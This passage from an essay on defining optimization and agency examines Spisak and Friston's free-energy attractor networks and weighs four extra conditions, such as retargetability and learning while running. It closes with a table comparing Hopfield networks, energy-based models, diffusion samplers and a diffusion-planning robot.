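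- **Robot trained on demonstrations:** people operating a robot with reversed controls would learn to compensate, and the new policy would copy them.

By this test, the adaptive system is the training process together with the model, or even the human demonstrators. The test therefore gives little support to the idea that a finished memory network or image sampler is an agent.

### Attractor networks as active inference

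Spisak and Friston (2025) describe attractor networks very differently, in terms usually applied to brains. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* derives a type of Hopfield network from the free energy principle, a theory that Karl Friston developed. According to this principle, anything that persists must keep its internal states separate from the outside world by a boundary of sensory and active states. The inside and the outside are statistically independent given the boundary. The theory holds that maintaining this separation is equivalent to inferring the causes of sensory input by lowering a quantity called variational free energy.

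Spisak and Friston apply this to each unit as well as to the whole network. Unit i has a value σᵢ between −1 and +1 and a bias bᵢ, which represents its prior evidence. With Jᵢⱼ as the weight from unit j to unit i, the network's long-run distribution is

p(σ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ bᵢσᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ (Jᵢⱼ + Jⱼᵢ)σᵢσⱼ)

This is a Hopfield network with noise and continuous values. Under the paper's assumptions, the two weights between a pair of units affect how often the state visits each region only through their sum. Any difference between them just makes the state circulate. In the two-unit network with weights of +1 and −1, for example, the weights cancel and the network visits its four states equally often.

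The network also learns while it runs. Write uᵢ for the bias of unit i plus its weighted input. The expected value of the unit is then L(uᵢ) = coth uᵢ − 1/uᵢ, and each weight changes in proportion to

σᵢσⱼ − L(uᵢ)σⱼ

The first term is the Hebbian rule, and the second subtracts what the network already predicts. If both units are at +1 and uᵢ is 3, the prediction is 0.67, so the weight grows a third as much as under the Hebbian rule alone.

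Spisak and Friston's network mainly stores what is new in each pattern. In one simulation, they trained 25 units on two images with a correlation of 0.77. The resulting attractors had a correlation of −0.19, and the network could combine them to reconstruct a third image. In another, they trained networks on ten handwritten digits and tested them on 1,787 unseen ones. Noisier dynamics during training helped the networks generalize, while less noise was better for restoring the ten training images.

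Spisak and Friston call this active inference, a term that suggests perception and action, but in their derivation a unit's actions are the signals it sends to other units. Their simulations test memory, generalization, sequence learning and resistance to forgetting, none of which requires the network to control anything outside itself.

The free energy principle is meant to apply to anything that persists, so it covers at least as much as Flint's definition. Describing a system "as if" it were making inferences therefore does little to separate agents from other attractors. The description may be useful for deriving learning rules, as it is here, without implying that the system has goals.

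The network complicates Kosoy's formula, "optimization plus learning". It has attractors and it learns during operation, so on a literal reading it has both. Most people would still not call it an agent, because it learns regularities in its input instead of how to bring about an outcome. The learning in the formula has to be about the world that the system steers.

### Adding a condition

Adding a condition to Flint's four tests would narrow the definition. Four candidates follow from his examples and the replies to them, but each excludes something its supporters might want to count as optimization.

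Requiring retargetability would exclude the ball and favour systems that accept a prompt or a goal. It would also exclude an agent whose goal was very hard to change, which is a poor result for safety purposes because such an agent might be especially dangerous.

Requiring a system to **cope with obstacles** would distinguish a robot that lifts the ball over a barrier from gravity. None of the three basic systems copes with obstacles well. Noise can carry a Langevin sampler over a low energy barrier, but only by chance. A diffusion planner can find routes around obstacles if they resemble those in its training data, so systems meet this condition to different degrees.

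The definition could require a system to **learn while running**, following Kosoy's proposal. This would exclude a chess program that searches with a fixed evaluation function, although Hubinger and colleagues' definition clearly includes such a program. A system with fixed weights could still meet the requirement if its internal state changed to record the results of its actions, but standard image samplers keep no such record.

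Requiring the target to be outside the system would separate a robot that arranges blocks from a program that arranges pixels. A thermostat would meet this condition, but a program that only solved equations would not. Flint treats the whole closed system as the unit of analysis, so nothing relevant is outside it. Applying the condition also requires separating the part that optimizes from the part it acts on, which he regards as impossible for many optimizing systems.

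The table applies the four conditions to the three basic systems and to a robot that replans with a diffusion model.

| Added condition | Hopfield network | Energy-based model | Diffusion sampler | Robot with a diffusion planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargetability | Partly, with a biasing input | Yes, with a class label or an added energy function | Yes, with a prompt early in the run | Yes, if it takes a goal as input |
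| Coping with obstacles | No | Low energy barriers only, by chance | No | Partly, if they resemble the training data |
| Learning while running | No in the 1982 version, yes in Spisak and Friston's | No | No | No |
| A target outside the system | No | No | No | Yes |
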